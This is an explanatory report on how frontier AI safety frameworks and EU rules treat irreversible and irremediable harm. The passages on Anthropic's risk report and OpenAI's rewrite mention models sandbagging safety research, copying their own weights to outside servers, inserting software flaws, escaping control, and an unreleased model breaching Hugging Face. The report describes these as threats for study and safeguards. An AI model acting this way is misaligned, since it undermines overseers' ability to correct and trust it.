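# How AI laws and frontier safety frameworks define irreversible and irremediable harm

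## What makes a harm irreversible or irremediable

Harm is irreversible if the earlier state cannot be restored, or can be restored only at extraordinary cost or after a very long time. Harm is irremediable if no feasible measure would repair, stop or make good the damage. Both ideas are older than AI policy. Lawmakers, AI companies and international panels now use them, in varying words, to identify the risks of advanced AI that deserve special care. The reasoning is that people may not get a second chance to apply what they learn from a mistake they cannot undo. The wording matters in practice because a company that commits to looking for irremediable harms will test its models for some dangers and not others.

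### Restoring and repairing

A change is reversible if someone can put the world back as it was. The harm it causes is remediable if someone can stop, repair or compensate for the damage. If thieves copy and circulate a hospital database containing patients' card numbers and diagnoses, the leak is irreversible because nobody can recall the copies. The financial harm is still remediable, since banks can cancel the cards, issue new numbers and refund the stolen money. The harm from exposing the diagnoses is irremediable because patients cannot replace their medical histories.

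Both properties differ from severity, meaning how grave a harm is and how many people it reaches. The card fraud may cost millions before the banks stop it, while a leaked diagnosis may cause one patient a bad week at work, yet only the fraud can be remedied. Both properties also differ from speed. Whether thieves copy the database in minutes or a clerk carries it out one file a week for ten years, the patients end up in the same position. Speed does change how long anyone has to step in.

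A harm can also reverse without anyone remedying it. For example, a patient with a virus that no drug can treat may recover in a week.

The economists Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, distinguished decisions by whether anyone can ameliorate their effects. Their example is a manufacturer who misjudges demand. He cannot unmake the batch, but he can adjust the next production run at negligible loss, so they treat the decision as reversible for practical purposes. Legal writing tends to combine reversibility and remedy. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes a loss as irreparable when nothing can restore the earlier state, which concerns reversibility, or when something can be done but is not enough, which mostly concerns remedy.

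Whether a harm counts as irreversible can depend heavily on the timescale. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, reviewed how environmental scientists use the word "irreversible" and found two senses. In the categorical sense, no return is possible, as with an extinct species. In the relative sense, a return is possible, but not within a period that people care about. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, uses the relative sense in its glossary, where a change is irreversible on a given timescale if natural recovery takes substantially longer than that timescale. Two influential studies of climate tipping points used a "political" horizon of less than 100 years and an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years, and many changes would count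 as irreversible on the first but not on the second.

Scientific articles are more likely to give a timescale for irreversibility than to define it. Of the 91 articles in which the idea was important, Buhr and colleagues found that just over half tied it to decades, centuries or millennia, but about three quarters gave no definition. Another 319 articles used the word only in passing, and 38 percent of those contained a warning, which suggests that scientists too sometimes use "irreversible" to raise alarm. That is harmless enough in a journal, but when the word appears in a legal text, someone eventually has to decide whether a particular harm fits it.

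### Where the words come from

The best-known legal use of "irreversible" is in Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under this principle, governments facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The declaration does not define "serious" or "irreversible".

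Under the wording "serious or irreversible", either property is enough for damage to qualify. "Serious and irreversible" would cover far less, because the damage would need to be both. Adding "irreversible" or "irremediable" to a definition widens it after "or" and narrows it after "and", so the conjunction is worth checking.

The best-known source of the term "irremediable" in human rights policy is the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a non-binding standard for how companies should treat the people their business affects. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed it in 2011. Under the commentary to Principle 14, companies should judge the severity of an impact by its "scale, scope and irremediable character". The UN's official guide, *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), defines scale as the gravity of the impact, scope as the number of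 people affected, and irremediability as any limits on the ability to restore those people to a situation at least the same as, or equivalent to, the one they were in before. One of these characteristics can be enough to make an impact severe.

Two features of that definition carry over to AI. First, whether a harm is irremediable depends on whether the victims can return to an equivalent position, and money counts only to the extent that it helps them do so. The guide lists apologies, compensation, fines and rehabilitation among the forms of remedy, so a family may receive a remedy for a death that remains irremediable. Second, irremediability is a matter of degree. "Any limits" on restoration is a much easier standard to meet than "no feasible measure", and a drafter who borrows the word without the explanation could mean either.

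A harm can also become irremediable over time. Under Principle 24, companies that cannot address every impact at once should start with the most severe and those that delay would make irremediable. The United Nations guide gives the example of unfairly dismissed workers. An employer that acts promptly can reinstate them, but after a long delay they may have moved away to look for other work, which makes reinstatement much harder even though the original wrong is no more serious. The guide adds that low probability alone does not justify delaying work on a severe risk, and that whether a company may legitimately wait depends largely on whether anyone could remedy the harm if it occurred.

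### Why irreversibility can justify acting early

The standard argument comes from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. They considered a virgin redwood forest that the authorities could either preserve or open to clear-cut logging, before anyone knew what preservation would be worth. A forest preserved this year can still be logged next year, but logging is for practical purposes final. Preservation therefore has an additional value because it keeps the other choice open. Economists call this option value or quasi-option value.

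An example with invented numbers shows where option value comes from. Suppose logging a forest earns 10, this year or next, and the standing forest will prove to be worth either 4 or 14, with even odds. The standing forest is worth 9 on average, so a planner who looks only at averages logs today. Now suppose a survey next year will reveal the true value. A planner who waits will keep the forest if it is worth 14 and log it for 10 if it is worth 4, which averages 12. The option value is the 2 gained by waiting instead of logging today, and waiting is worthwhile as long as the delay costs less than that. If loggers could restore the forest at no cost, the option value would disappear, because the planner could log today and restore the forest if the survey showed it was worth 14.

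As the OECD sets it out, the argument for waiting requires uncertainty, something irreversible, and a real chance of learning more. If nobody is going to gather more evidence, waiting gains nothing. The argument also applies to AI, at least to decisions about release. A developer that keeps a model's weights private this month can publish them next month, with another month's evidence about what the model can do, but it cannot take them back once it has published them.

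Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, accepts the argument but objects that people use the word "irreversible" loosely. In one sense, he writes, every loss is irreversible, "simply because time is linear". Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working never gets the afternoon back, and a government that delays an oil project by five years can't go back and produce oil in those years. Whether an act counts as irreversible depends on how narrowly one describes it. A loss also isn't important just because it is permanent. Pulling a wisdom tooth is irreversible, but it doesn't call for a special principle to prevent it.

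Sunstein's second objection matters more in practice. Irreversible losses usually lie on both sides of a decision. Money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered either, and a country that gives up coal may turn to nuclear power, which has permanent risks of its own. Similarly, if a useful medical AI model is held back for a year, some patients will never get the treatment they would have had that year. Sunstein still thinks the permanent losses from warming justify the permanent costs of larger cuts in emissions, but he has to compare the two to reach that conclusion, because both are irreversible.

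Fisher and Krutilla had already answered the point about time with a practical test: whether anyone can ameliorate the consequences. If Yellowstone stays a national park, a later legislature can still open it to geothermal power, but if a power company drains the superheated water first, the geysers stop and no technique brings them back. Sunstein adds a consideration missing from money-based accounts. When people call the loss of a species irreversible, they often mean that it was unique and that no sum of money is the same kind of thing. A definition that avoids his objection therefore has to state what people lose, over what timescale, and what would count as an adequate substitute.

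### Three kinds of irreversible harm and four test cases

Irreversible or irremediable harm from advanced AI tends to take one of three forms. Physical loss means death, injury, or the destruction of property or the environment. Diffusion means the spread of model weights, methods or dangerous knowledge to people nobody can get them back from. (Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone with the file and suitable computers can run the model.) Entrenchment means a lasting shift in power, dependence or institutions that the people affected can no longer undo by ordinary means, such as elections, courts or switching to another supplier.

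Death, diffusion and entrenchment are irreversible for different reasons. Death is irreversible in the categorical sense, although much property damage is not. Diffusion is irreversible because copying is easy and a recall would have to reach every copy, including hidden ones. It ends the situation in which only a few people held the thing, possibly before anyone is hurt. Entrenchment is the least clear-cut, because the old constitution still exists on paper and could physically be restored. The Yellowstone argument rests on the assumption that a legislature can repeal what it has enacted, and that assumption fails under entrenchment.

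Four cases, used throughout what follows, show how differently a definition can treat these kinds of harm.

In the first case, attackers use AI to bring down a regional electricity grid, and engineers restore power within two days. The outage may affect millions of people and cause very large financial losses, but insurers or the state can pay for most of those losses. The outage is severe in scope, fast, and reversible. If someone dies because a ventilator stopped, however, that death is irreversible, so whether the harm counts as reversible depends on whether one describes the outage or its victims.

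The second case is an engineered pathogen that someone releases in a city after an AI system helped to design it. The deaths are irreversible and irremediable on any reasonable definition, but quarantine and vaccines might stop the outbreak. A clause about harm that no measure can "stop" could therefore cover the deaths that have already occurred but not the epidemic.

When a dangerous model's weights leak and people around the world copy them, diffusion alone makes the leak irreversible. Whether anyone can remedy it depends on what the model can help people do. If it finds holes in software, defenders can patch many of them, much as banks replace stolen card numbers. If it helps people make pathogens, defenders have far fewer options. In either case, the leak causes no deaths or physical damage on the day it happens.

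In the last case, a ruling group uses AI for surveillance, policing and administration until it no longer depends on the cooperation of people who might refuse, and so cannot be removed. This need not involve killing anyone or destroying property, and it may take years, with no single day on which the harm occurs. Calling the result irreversible is a prediction that could be wrong, because regimes that looked permanent have fallen. The harm is best described as irreversible in the relative sense, meaning within the lifetimes of the people who live under the regime.

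### Four kinds of document and four uses of the clause

The texts that apply these ideas to AI fall into four groups. Frontier safety frameworks are developers' published policies on which severe risks they test their most advanced models for and what they will do when a model crosses a threshold. The European Union has a binding AI Act and a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025. The Code's Safety and Security chapter covers "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Several US states have passed or debated frontier-model laws, whose scope depends on terms such as "catastrophic risk" or "critical harm", defined mostly in deaths, injuries and dollars. International reports assess the risks of advanced AI to inform governments and are not binding.

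One use of a reversibility clause is as an entry condition, which a risk must meet before the document covers it. American courts have long applied such a condition to preliminary injunctions, orders that keep things as they are until a trial. They deny the injunction unless the plaintiff shows that "irreparable harm" is likely. Sunstein notes that irreparability is necessary but not sufficient, because the harm must also be serious. An entry condition of this kind would exclude the two-day power cut, however many people it affected.

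A clause can instead treat permanence as one of several factors to weigh, as the UN Guiding Principles do. The power cut may then qualify because of its scope, and the ruling group may qualify because the harm is irremediable, even if nobody has died. However, two honest assessors can weigh the same facts and disagree.

Whether a harm is reversible can also determine whether it must be reported. The US National Environmental Policy Act has a related requirement that federal agencies discuss any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" in a proposed project before making them. A duty to report an AI incident begins after something has gone wrong, so it informs the authorities but doesn't require anyone to have looked for the danger beforehand.

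Drafters may instead leave out reversibility and count casualties or costs. Such a rule is easier to apply because a court can count deaths more easily than it can predict whether a government will ever fall. But the rule treats a billion dollars of damage the same whether or not a city can rebuild in a year.

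## Irremediability as an entry condition in developer frameworks

Meta and OpenAI both use remediability to decide which risks their frontier safety frameworks cover. Each company commits to testing its models for a risk only if the risk is "instantaneous or irremediable" and meets several other requirements. Because of the "or", a harm that people can fully repair still meets this condition if it happens quickly enough.

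### Meta's four criteria and OpenAI's five

The phrase comes from version 1.1 of Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025). Meta starts with outcomes it wants to prevent, such as an automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network. Its staff and outside experts work out how someone could use AI to cause the outcome, and describe an essential part of that route as a "threat scenario". Meta then tests whether a model would enable the scenario. It built the framework around outcomes because the ones worth preventing mostly stay the same as AI capabilities change.

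Meta lists an outcome only if it is plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. It then writes threat scenarios for the outcome, runs tests and applies thresholds. Under version 1.1, Meta would stop developing a model that "uniquely" enabled a scenario if Meta could not mitigate the risk. None of these commitments apply to an outcome that fails any of the four criteria, although Meta may assess it elsewhere in the company.

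Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* followed in April 2025, with five criteria and a footnote crediting Meta's framework as a partial source. OpenAI applies its criteria to capabilities rather than outcomes. A capability becomes a "Tracked Category" if it creates a risk that meets all five. OpenAI then measures it for every deployment the framework covers and sets two thresholds for it, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

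If a capability could contribute to severe harm but does not meet all the criteria, OpenAI can make it a "Research Category". OpenAI then studies how the harm might occur and how to measure the capability, but does not set High and Critical thresholds for it.

| Criterion | Meta, version 1.1 | OpenAI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | There is a causal pathway to the outcome, with at least one scenario Meta can simulate | There is a causal pathway to a severe harm, enabled by frontier AI |
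| Measurable | No separate criterion | OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for the harm |
| Catastrophic or severe | Effects are "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible" | Thousands of people die or suffer grave injury, or the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Net new | Nobody can do this now, at that scale or cost, with existing tools | Nobody can do this now with existing tools (those of 2021, for example) and no frontier AI |
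| Instantaneous or irremediable | Catastrophic effects must be "immediately felt, or inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate" | Severe harms must be "immediately felt, or are inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate" |

OpenAI's "measurable" criterion is only partly new. Meta already required, under "plausible", a scenario it could simulate. OpenAI made this a separate and stricter criterion, so a danger that experts can describe but nobody can test for doesn't meet it.

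The two companies differ more on severity. Meta considers permanence twice, asking whether the effects are "potentially irreversible" and whether anyone can remedy them. Its definition of "catastrophic" requires effects to be large, devastating and potentially irreversible all at once, although the word "potentially" makes the last condition easy to satisfy. Meta gives no figures.

OpenAI replaced irreversibility with figures in the severity criterion of its Preparedness Framework. It says it set the threshold high so that the gravest risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers smaller harms. The threshold is specific to that framework. OpenAI notes in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with models under the EU AI Act, that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

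### What the "or" lets in

Written out as logic, OpenAI covers a risk if it is:

*plausible AND measurable AND severe AND net new AND (instantaneous OR irremediable)*

Meta's version omits "measurable" and uses "catastrophic" instead of "severe". In both versions, a harm fails the part in parentheses only if it is slow and people can remedy it. Irremediability is therefore one of two ways to meet the condition, and under OpenAI's wording a harm can qualify without being either irremediable or irreversible.

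Summaries tend to omit that OpenAI's criterion also covers immediate harm that can be remedied. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* listed the five criteria as plausible, measurable, severe, novel and irreversible. Under that version, a ruinous cyberattack would fall outside the framework if engineers could rebuild everything it broke. OpenAI's actual wording includes such an attack because its victims feel the damage at once.

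OpenAI introduces the criteria with "if" and not "only if", so the wording allows it to track a capability that fails one of them. But it describes Research Categories as capabilities that do not meet the criteria, which suggests that it treats all five as necessary. OpenAI also calls the process "holistic", and an internal group of company leaders reviews and approves the threat models, so nobody outside the company can be sure from the list alone whether a capability would qualify.

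Several words in the last criterion are not entirely clear. Both companies measure speed from the moment the outcome is "realized", so a plot that takes five years to prepare still counts as instantaneous if people suffer as soon as it succeeds. Whether harm is instantaneous therefore depends on which event a company picks as the outcome. The harm is immediate if the outcome is a terrorist cell's attack with a biological weapon, but not if the outcome is the cell acquiring the weapon.

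"Inevitable" causes a different problem, because neither company specifies when inevitability should be judged. Suppose a chemical leaks into a town's well, and people drink the water for ten years before anyone falls ill. Closing the well in the first year would have prevented most of the illness, so the illness was not inevitable at that point. By the tenth year no treatment will make those people healthy again, so the harm is irremediable in the ordinary sense that no feasible measure would repair it. Whether it meets the criterion depends on which year is used.

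Meta's and OpenAI's criteria include nothing like the United Nations rule that companies should prioritize harms that delay would make irremediable. A slow harm that people could still remedy at the time of the assessment does not meet the criteria, even if it will soon be too late to remedy it.

The word "feasible", by contrast, broadens what counts as irremediable. A remedy that exists only in theory, or that nobody could afford, is not feasible, so a harm can be irremediable even if repair is physically possible. The companies do not define how expensive or difficult a remedy must be to count as infeasible.

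### The four test cases

All four of the earlier test cases can meet the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion. When a case fails or is doubtful, it is usually because of one of the other criteria.

| Case | Felt at once? | No feasible remedy? | Meets the last criterion? | More likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-day power cut | Yes | No | Yes | OpenAI's severity bar |
| Engineered pathogen | Within days or weeks | Yes, for the deaths | Yes | None, if AI made the attack newly possible |
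| Leaked model weights | No | Depends on what the model can do | Only if defenders have no answer | Severity, if the model cannot contribute to mass harm |
| Ruling group nobody can remove | No | Yes, if the prediction is right | Yes | Severity and measurability |

The power cut meets the criterion because millions of people lose electricity at the same moment, even though engineers restore the supply two days later. OpenAI would probably still exclude it because the losses are too small. Even if 10 million people lost 1,000 dollars each, the total would be 10 billion dollars, far short of "hundreds of billions". But a longer, nationwide outage that cost 300 billion dollars would meet the threshold, even if the power came back everywhere and insurers paid every claim. OpenAI's framework can therefore cover severe harms that are fully reversible.

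The power cut is harder to classify under Meta's version 1.1, which sets no dollar threshold but requires "potentially irreversible" effects. A large outage could easily kill someone who depends on a ventilator, and that possibility seems to satisfy the requirement. Whether a handful of deaths makes a two-day outage "devastating" is a matter of judgment.

Engineered pathogens are the case both companies most obviously had in mind, but they fit the wording awkwardly. People infected with a virus may feel nothing for a week or two, and quarantine and vaccines may stop the outbreak before it reaches most of the population. On a very strict reading, the epidemic is therefore neither immediately felt nor inevitable, but neither company can mean this, because both include biological weapons in scope. In its account of the Critical threshold for biology, OpenAI worries that a novel agent could cause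 millions of deaths "with few available societal safeguards". This standard is more lenient than requiring that there be no feasible measures, and it fits epidemics much better.

The leak of a dangerous model's weights causes no immediate deaths or damage, so it can meet the criterion only by being irremediable. The criterion requires severe harm to be inevitable, which the permanence of the copies does not guarantee. The leak of a model that finds software flaws probably doesn't qualify, because defenders can patch many of them, while the leak of one that helps people make pathogens may well qualify. In practice, both companies treat a leak as a way for other harms to occur. They limit access to a model's weights once the model crosses a threshold, which requires a finding that it could contribute to an attack.

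A leak can also affect the "net new" criterion. In version 1.1, Meta asked whether people could already bring about the outcome with "existing tools and resources", and it did not exclude AI. Once a leaked model lets anyone carry out an attack, that attack is possible with existing tools, so a later model with the same ability adds nothing new. A permanent leak could therefore remove a risk from the framework. OpenAI avoids this problem by comparing its models with what people could do without frontier AI.

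OpenAI has a separate provision for when another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust its own safeguards, but only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. One company's irreversible release can therefore lead another to lower its protections.

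The remaining case is a ruling group that uses AI for surveillance and policing until nobody can remove it. Reaching that position may take years, so this case too has to qualify as irremediable. It does if elections, courts and strikes no longer work and no other feasible measure would remove the group. The "net new" requirement is not hard to meet either. Regimes have lasted for decades without AI, but they needed many people to cooperate, and both companies count an outcome as new if AI makes it possible at a much lower cost.

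OpenAI's severity threshold is the main obstacle. The group may kill few people and the economy may keep growing, so the case falls far short of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Another obstacle is that the risk is hard to measure. A developer can test whether a model does the work of a surveillance analyst, but it is much harder to test how close that brings a government to being irremovable, which also depends on its soldiers, judges and neighbors. Loosening the word "irremediable" would therefore not get OpenAI to track this risk.

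Meta's criteria are more open on this point. They set no casualty figure for "devastating", and the loss of any means of removing a government could reasonably count. The case would then depend on whether Meta could define a scenario it could simulate.

### Meta's explanation of what falls outside

In 2026, Meta replaced its framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which adds loss of control to the risk domains and changes the thresholds. A model now reaches the High threshold if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, even if it would not uniquely enable one. The new framework keeps the four entry criteria almost word for word. The only real change is to "net new": Meta now compares its models with what people could do without general-purpose AI. This closes the gap that a leak could have opened.

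Meta also added a note below the criteria saying that some catastrophic harms may not meet all four and "may unfold gradually or be partially remediable". It says these harms are still serious and that safety and integrity processes outside the framework address them.

The two examples do not match the criterion very well. A gradual harm still qualifies if nobody can remedy it, and a partly remediable harm still qualifies if people feel it immediately. A harm must be both gradual and partly remediable to be excluded, but Meta joined the two properties with "or".

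One explanation is loose drafting. Meta says only that such harms "may" fail, which is true because a gradual harm fails if it is also remediable. On this reading, the sentence changes nothing. The more worrying possibility is that Meta has come to read its own "or" as an "and", and in practice expects a harm to be both fast and irremediable.

Meta's list of risks is good evidence against that second reading. Meta does not try to predict when loss of control would cause damage, but assumes that catastrophic harm would "eventually" follow once an AI system stops performing as intended. A harm that arrives eventually is not immediately felt, so loss of control can be on the list only because people could not recover from it. If Meta required both properties, it would have to drop one of its three risk domains. OpenAI's practice supports the same conclusion. It tracks AI self-improvement because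 a rapid, hard-to-follow acceleration in capabilities is a "potentially irremediable" risk, without claiming that anyone would feel the harm immediately.

The phrase "partially remediable" could matter more than "gradually". The criterion requires "a lack of feasible measures to remediate", which could refer to measures that remedy the harm completely or to measures that help at all. Meta's explanation suggests that a partial remedy may be enough to disqualify a slow harm. On that reading, the criterion would exclude nearly every slow harm, because nearly all of them can be partly remedied. Under the irremovable ruling group, for example, some people could emigrate, other countries could offer asylum, and a few officials might face sanctions. These measures would make the harm partially remediable, even though the population still could not change its government.

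If a remedy repairs only half the damage, the harm is still irremediable to some degree under the "any limits" standard in the United Nations guidance, but it may fall outside Meta's framework.

Meta does not apply its explanation strictly either. The 2026 framework lists large-scale fraud among its cybersecurity outcomes, including "pig butchering", in which a scammer often spends weeks or months winning a victim's trust before stealing their money. The damage across a population builds up gradually, and banks can sometimes recover part of the money. Meta could fairly reply that each victim feels the loss as soon as the money is gone, but one can describe almost any gradual harm as many sudden ones. People living under an irremovable government also lose particular things on particular days, such as a job, a newspaper or a court case. Whether a harm counts as "instantaneous" depends heavily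 on how closely one looks, much as Sunstein found with "irreversible".

Meta's framework applies some protections only to risks that meet its criteria. For these risks, Meta has to show that safeguards work before it deploys a model above the High threshold, and it publishes a report on the tests and the reasons for its decision. Other parts of Meta may handle the remaining harms well, but the framework does not commit them to using the same thresholds or publishing the same kind of report.

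### The argument for a narrow scope

The fullest defense of this approach comes from the developers' own industry body. In June 2025 its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and all of them had published frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) names four features that make a risk suitable for such a framework:

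- **Heightened marginal risk:** the model adds danger beyond what existing tools, such as search engines, already allow.
- **Severity and scale:** the result could be severe harm to many people, or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars.
- **Credibility:** there is a believable route to extreme harm, even if it is an unlikely one.
- **Velocity and irreversibility:** the impacts could be "instantaneous or potentially irreversible once triggered".

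The Forum's criteria closely resemble Meta's, with "irreversible" in place of "irremediable". The Forum uses them to describe where frameworks are most useful, but it also recommends them for deciding whether to add a newly discovered risk to a framework, which makes them close to an entry condition.

The Forum bases its case on what the frameworks require. A developer that finds a covered danger may have to withhold a model or stop training it, which is very expensive and, for most problems, the wrong response. Suppose a model gives slightly wrong tax advice. The developer learns of the error from complaints and corrects the model, and users amend their returns. A company that promised to stop development over every such problem would either stop constantly or come to treat the promise lightly. Ordinary risk management works for these cases because people can learn from the mistake and repair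 it.

The Forum writes that fast and irreversible harms usually come without adequate warning signs, so developers may not have time to react. Only prevention works against such harms, and a company has to prepare before there is any evidence of them happening. This applies Arrow and Fisher's argument to a company's safety budget.

The Forum adds that governments broadly agree about these dangers, whereas views of many other AI risks differ between cultures. It also says that the narrow set of risks suits methods borrowed from safety engineering. Nuclear power and finance also reserve exceptional precautions for a few extreme risks. The British government's National Risk Register classes an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or economic damage of tens of billions of pounds.

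This is a good argument for leaving out slow harms that are easy to repair, but a weaker one for leaving out those that are hard to repair. A slow harm may give years of warning, but the warning is useful only if someone can still act on it, and the Forum does not explain what should happen if they cannot. The Forum is also inconsistent about whether speed is required. The heading joins "velocity" and "irreversibility" with "and", the definition below it uses "or", and the introduction describes the risks as "severe and irreversible" without mentioning speed.

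A harm can also become harder to repair after a company has decided to leave it out of its framework. A government agency that has just started using an AI system can still return to its old procedures, but it may not be able to once the staff who knew them have retired. Regular review would help. Meta has committed to reviewing its framework at least once a year, and OpenAI has committed to reviewing its Tracked Categories periodically or when it learns something significant. How well this works depends on whether reviewers check if a remedy still exists, and the criteria do not tell them to.

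Requiring broad international agreement that an outcome is harmful makes a framework easier to defend, but it also gives those who would benefit from a harm some say in whether it counts. Governments agree that a pandemic is bad for everyone, but they do not agree about who should hold power, and a government that stood to gain from the entrenchment of power would have reason to dispute that it was a harm.

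The Forum also cites a US Federal Emergency Management Agency definition that covers more than deaths and economic damage. The agency defines a catastrophic incident as one with extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption, whose effects may extend to "national morale, and/or government functions". An attack that killed nobody but stopped a government from working could qualify. Under OpenAI's definition, the same attack would qualify only if its economic cost were high enough.

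### Frameworks that also cover reversible harm

Forum members do not have to adopt Meta's test. The Forum notes that the industry has no standard numerical definition of severity, and OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars is about ten times the Forum's tens of billions. In June 2025, each member's framework covered at least two of three subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and AI systems that act autonomously in dangerous ways.

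The Forum uses the word "irreversible" only for the weapons. It includes cyberattacks because they could disrupt essential services, with large economic and social effects, and autonomous AI partly because systems could improve themselves faster than anyone can govern them. A framework can therefore cover all three subjects without requiring irreversibility, and requiring it for cyberattacks would be odd.

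Anthropic uses reversibility at a later stage. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the danger that Anthropic's models might act against the company's intentions, and divides the possible harms into "reversible threats" and "irreversible threats". Anthropic argues separately for each group that catastrophic harm from its internal use of the models is likely to be mitigated. Since the assessment includes reversible threats, Anthropic evidently thinks a harm can be both catastrophic and reversible.

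Separate arguments make sense because the two kinds of threat call for different safeguards. If a model inserts a flaw into software and an engineer can later remove it, checking the logs the next day may be enough. If a model sends its own weights to an outside server, a next-day check is too late, so a safeguard has to block the transfer. Anthropic uses both approaches, monitoring its models' activity after the fact and also relying on sandboxes, code reviews and security around the weights.

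Anthropic's report departs from Meta's and OpenAI's approach by assessing reversible threats, including "diffuse sandbagging", which gets its own argument. Sandbagging is when a model performs worse than it could, and the diffuse kind is spread thinly over a lot of work. If a model did this to a company's safety research, nobody would notice on any particular day, but staff could redo the research once they found out. The "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion excludes such slow, repairable harm, at least until the weakened research leads to something worse.

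| Document | How large the harm must be | What permanence or remedy decides |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2026 | "Large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible"; no figure | Whether the framework covers the risk, unless the harm is immediate |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Whether OpenAI tracks the capability, unless the harm is immediate |
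| Frontier Model Forum, June 2025 | Severe harm to many people, or tens of billions of dollars | Whether a framework is a suitable tool, unless the harm is immediate |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | "Catastrophic harm" | Which argument about mitigation applies to a threat already under assessment |

### OpenAI's planned rewrite

OpenAI's criteria may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. One unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI wrote in the 2025 version that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

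OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, 2026, that its model Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first time it had placed any model at that level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The announcement still linked to the April 2025 update of the framework.

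Cybersecurity is also the category that depends most on OpenAI's criterion accepting harm that is either immediate or irremediable. Defenders can patch flaws, rebuild systems from backups and refund stolen money, so much of the damage from even a very large cyberattack is remediable. Cybersecurity qualifies because people feel the damage immediately. If OpenAI kept only "irremediable" in the new version, the case for tracking cybersecurity, which led to its first Critical designation, would rest on attacks that kill people or destroy something irreplaceable.

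## Irreversibility as one factor among several in European rules

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must assess four risks, including large-scale cyberattacks, whether or not the harm would be reversible. For any other risk, they consider how hard the harm would be to reverse alongside eight other characteristics. Irreversibility is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a harm to fall within the Code.

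### How EU law selects the models

The AI Act's duties on systemic risk apply only to the developers of certain general-purpose models. A model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", according to *Article 51* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk. Regulators presume that a model has these capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or arithmetic calculations. The Commission can also designate a model by its own decision.

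The Commission makes these designations using seven criteria in Annex XIII of the EU AI Act: the number of parameters, the training data, the computing power used in training, the types of input and output, benchmark results, reach among businesses, and the number of registered end-users. None of them concerns reversibility or distinguishes a model that people can download from one that stays on its developer's servers.

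The Commission can update the list without new legislation from the European Parliament, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52*. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended many other parts of the Act in July 2026 but did not change the seven criteria.

### From a possible harm to a systemic risk

Once a model is in scope, its developer must identify its systemic risks. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) uses the definition in Article 3(65) of the Act as its starting point. A systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the developer through the businesses that build on the model to the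 people who use their products.

The definition is broader than its reference to the market suggests. The impact may come from the models' reach, or from foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition does not include permanence, which the Code adds in an appendix.

Measure 2.1 of the Code takes a signatory through these steps:

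1. It compiles a list of risks that could stem from the model and be systemic. The list has to draw on five types of risk, in Appendix 1.1, which match the five kinds of negative effect in the Act. The signatory also takes into account past incidents, near misses, what it knows about similar models, and relevant information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
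2. It analyses the relevant characteristics of each risk, such as its nature (Appendix 1.2) and its sources (Appendix 1.3).
3. On the basis of that analysis, it identifies the systemic risks that stem from the model.
4. It adds the four "specified" risks in Appendix 1.4, whatever the analysis showed. These are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

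The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin says the final Code "tries to split the difference" between a fixed list and an open one. It also points out that the fixed list still leaves out fundamental rights, so a signatory has to identify most threats to them through the open list.

For each risk it identifies, a signatory must write scenarios, evaluate the model, estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the signatory may not go ahead with the model until it has reduced the risk. None of these requirements apply to a harm that the signatory does not identify as a risk.

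For the first step, Samwald and colleagues give many examples that signatories "will draw upon". Some, such as major accidents and threats to democratic processes, also appear in Recital 110 of the EU AI Act, part of the law's explanatory preamble. Others are public mental health, privacy, the environment, the welfare of animals and other non-humans, and "concentration of power". The Code does not define concentration of power, so the phrase could cover a government, a company or a small group inside either. Signatories have to consider it when they compile their list of risks, but they don't have to conclude that it is a systemic risk of their model.

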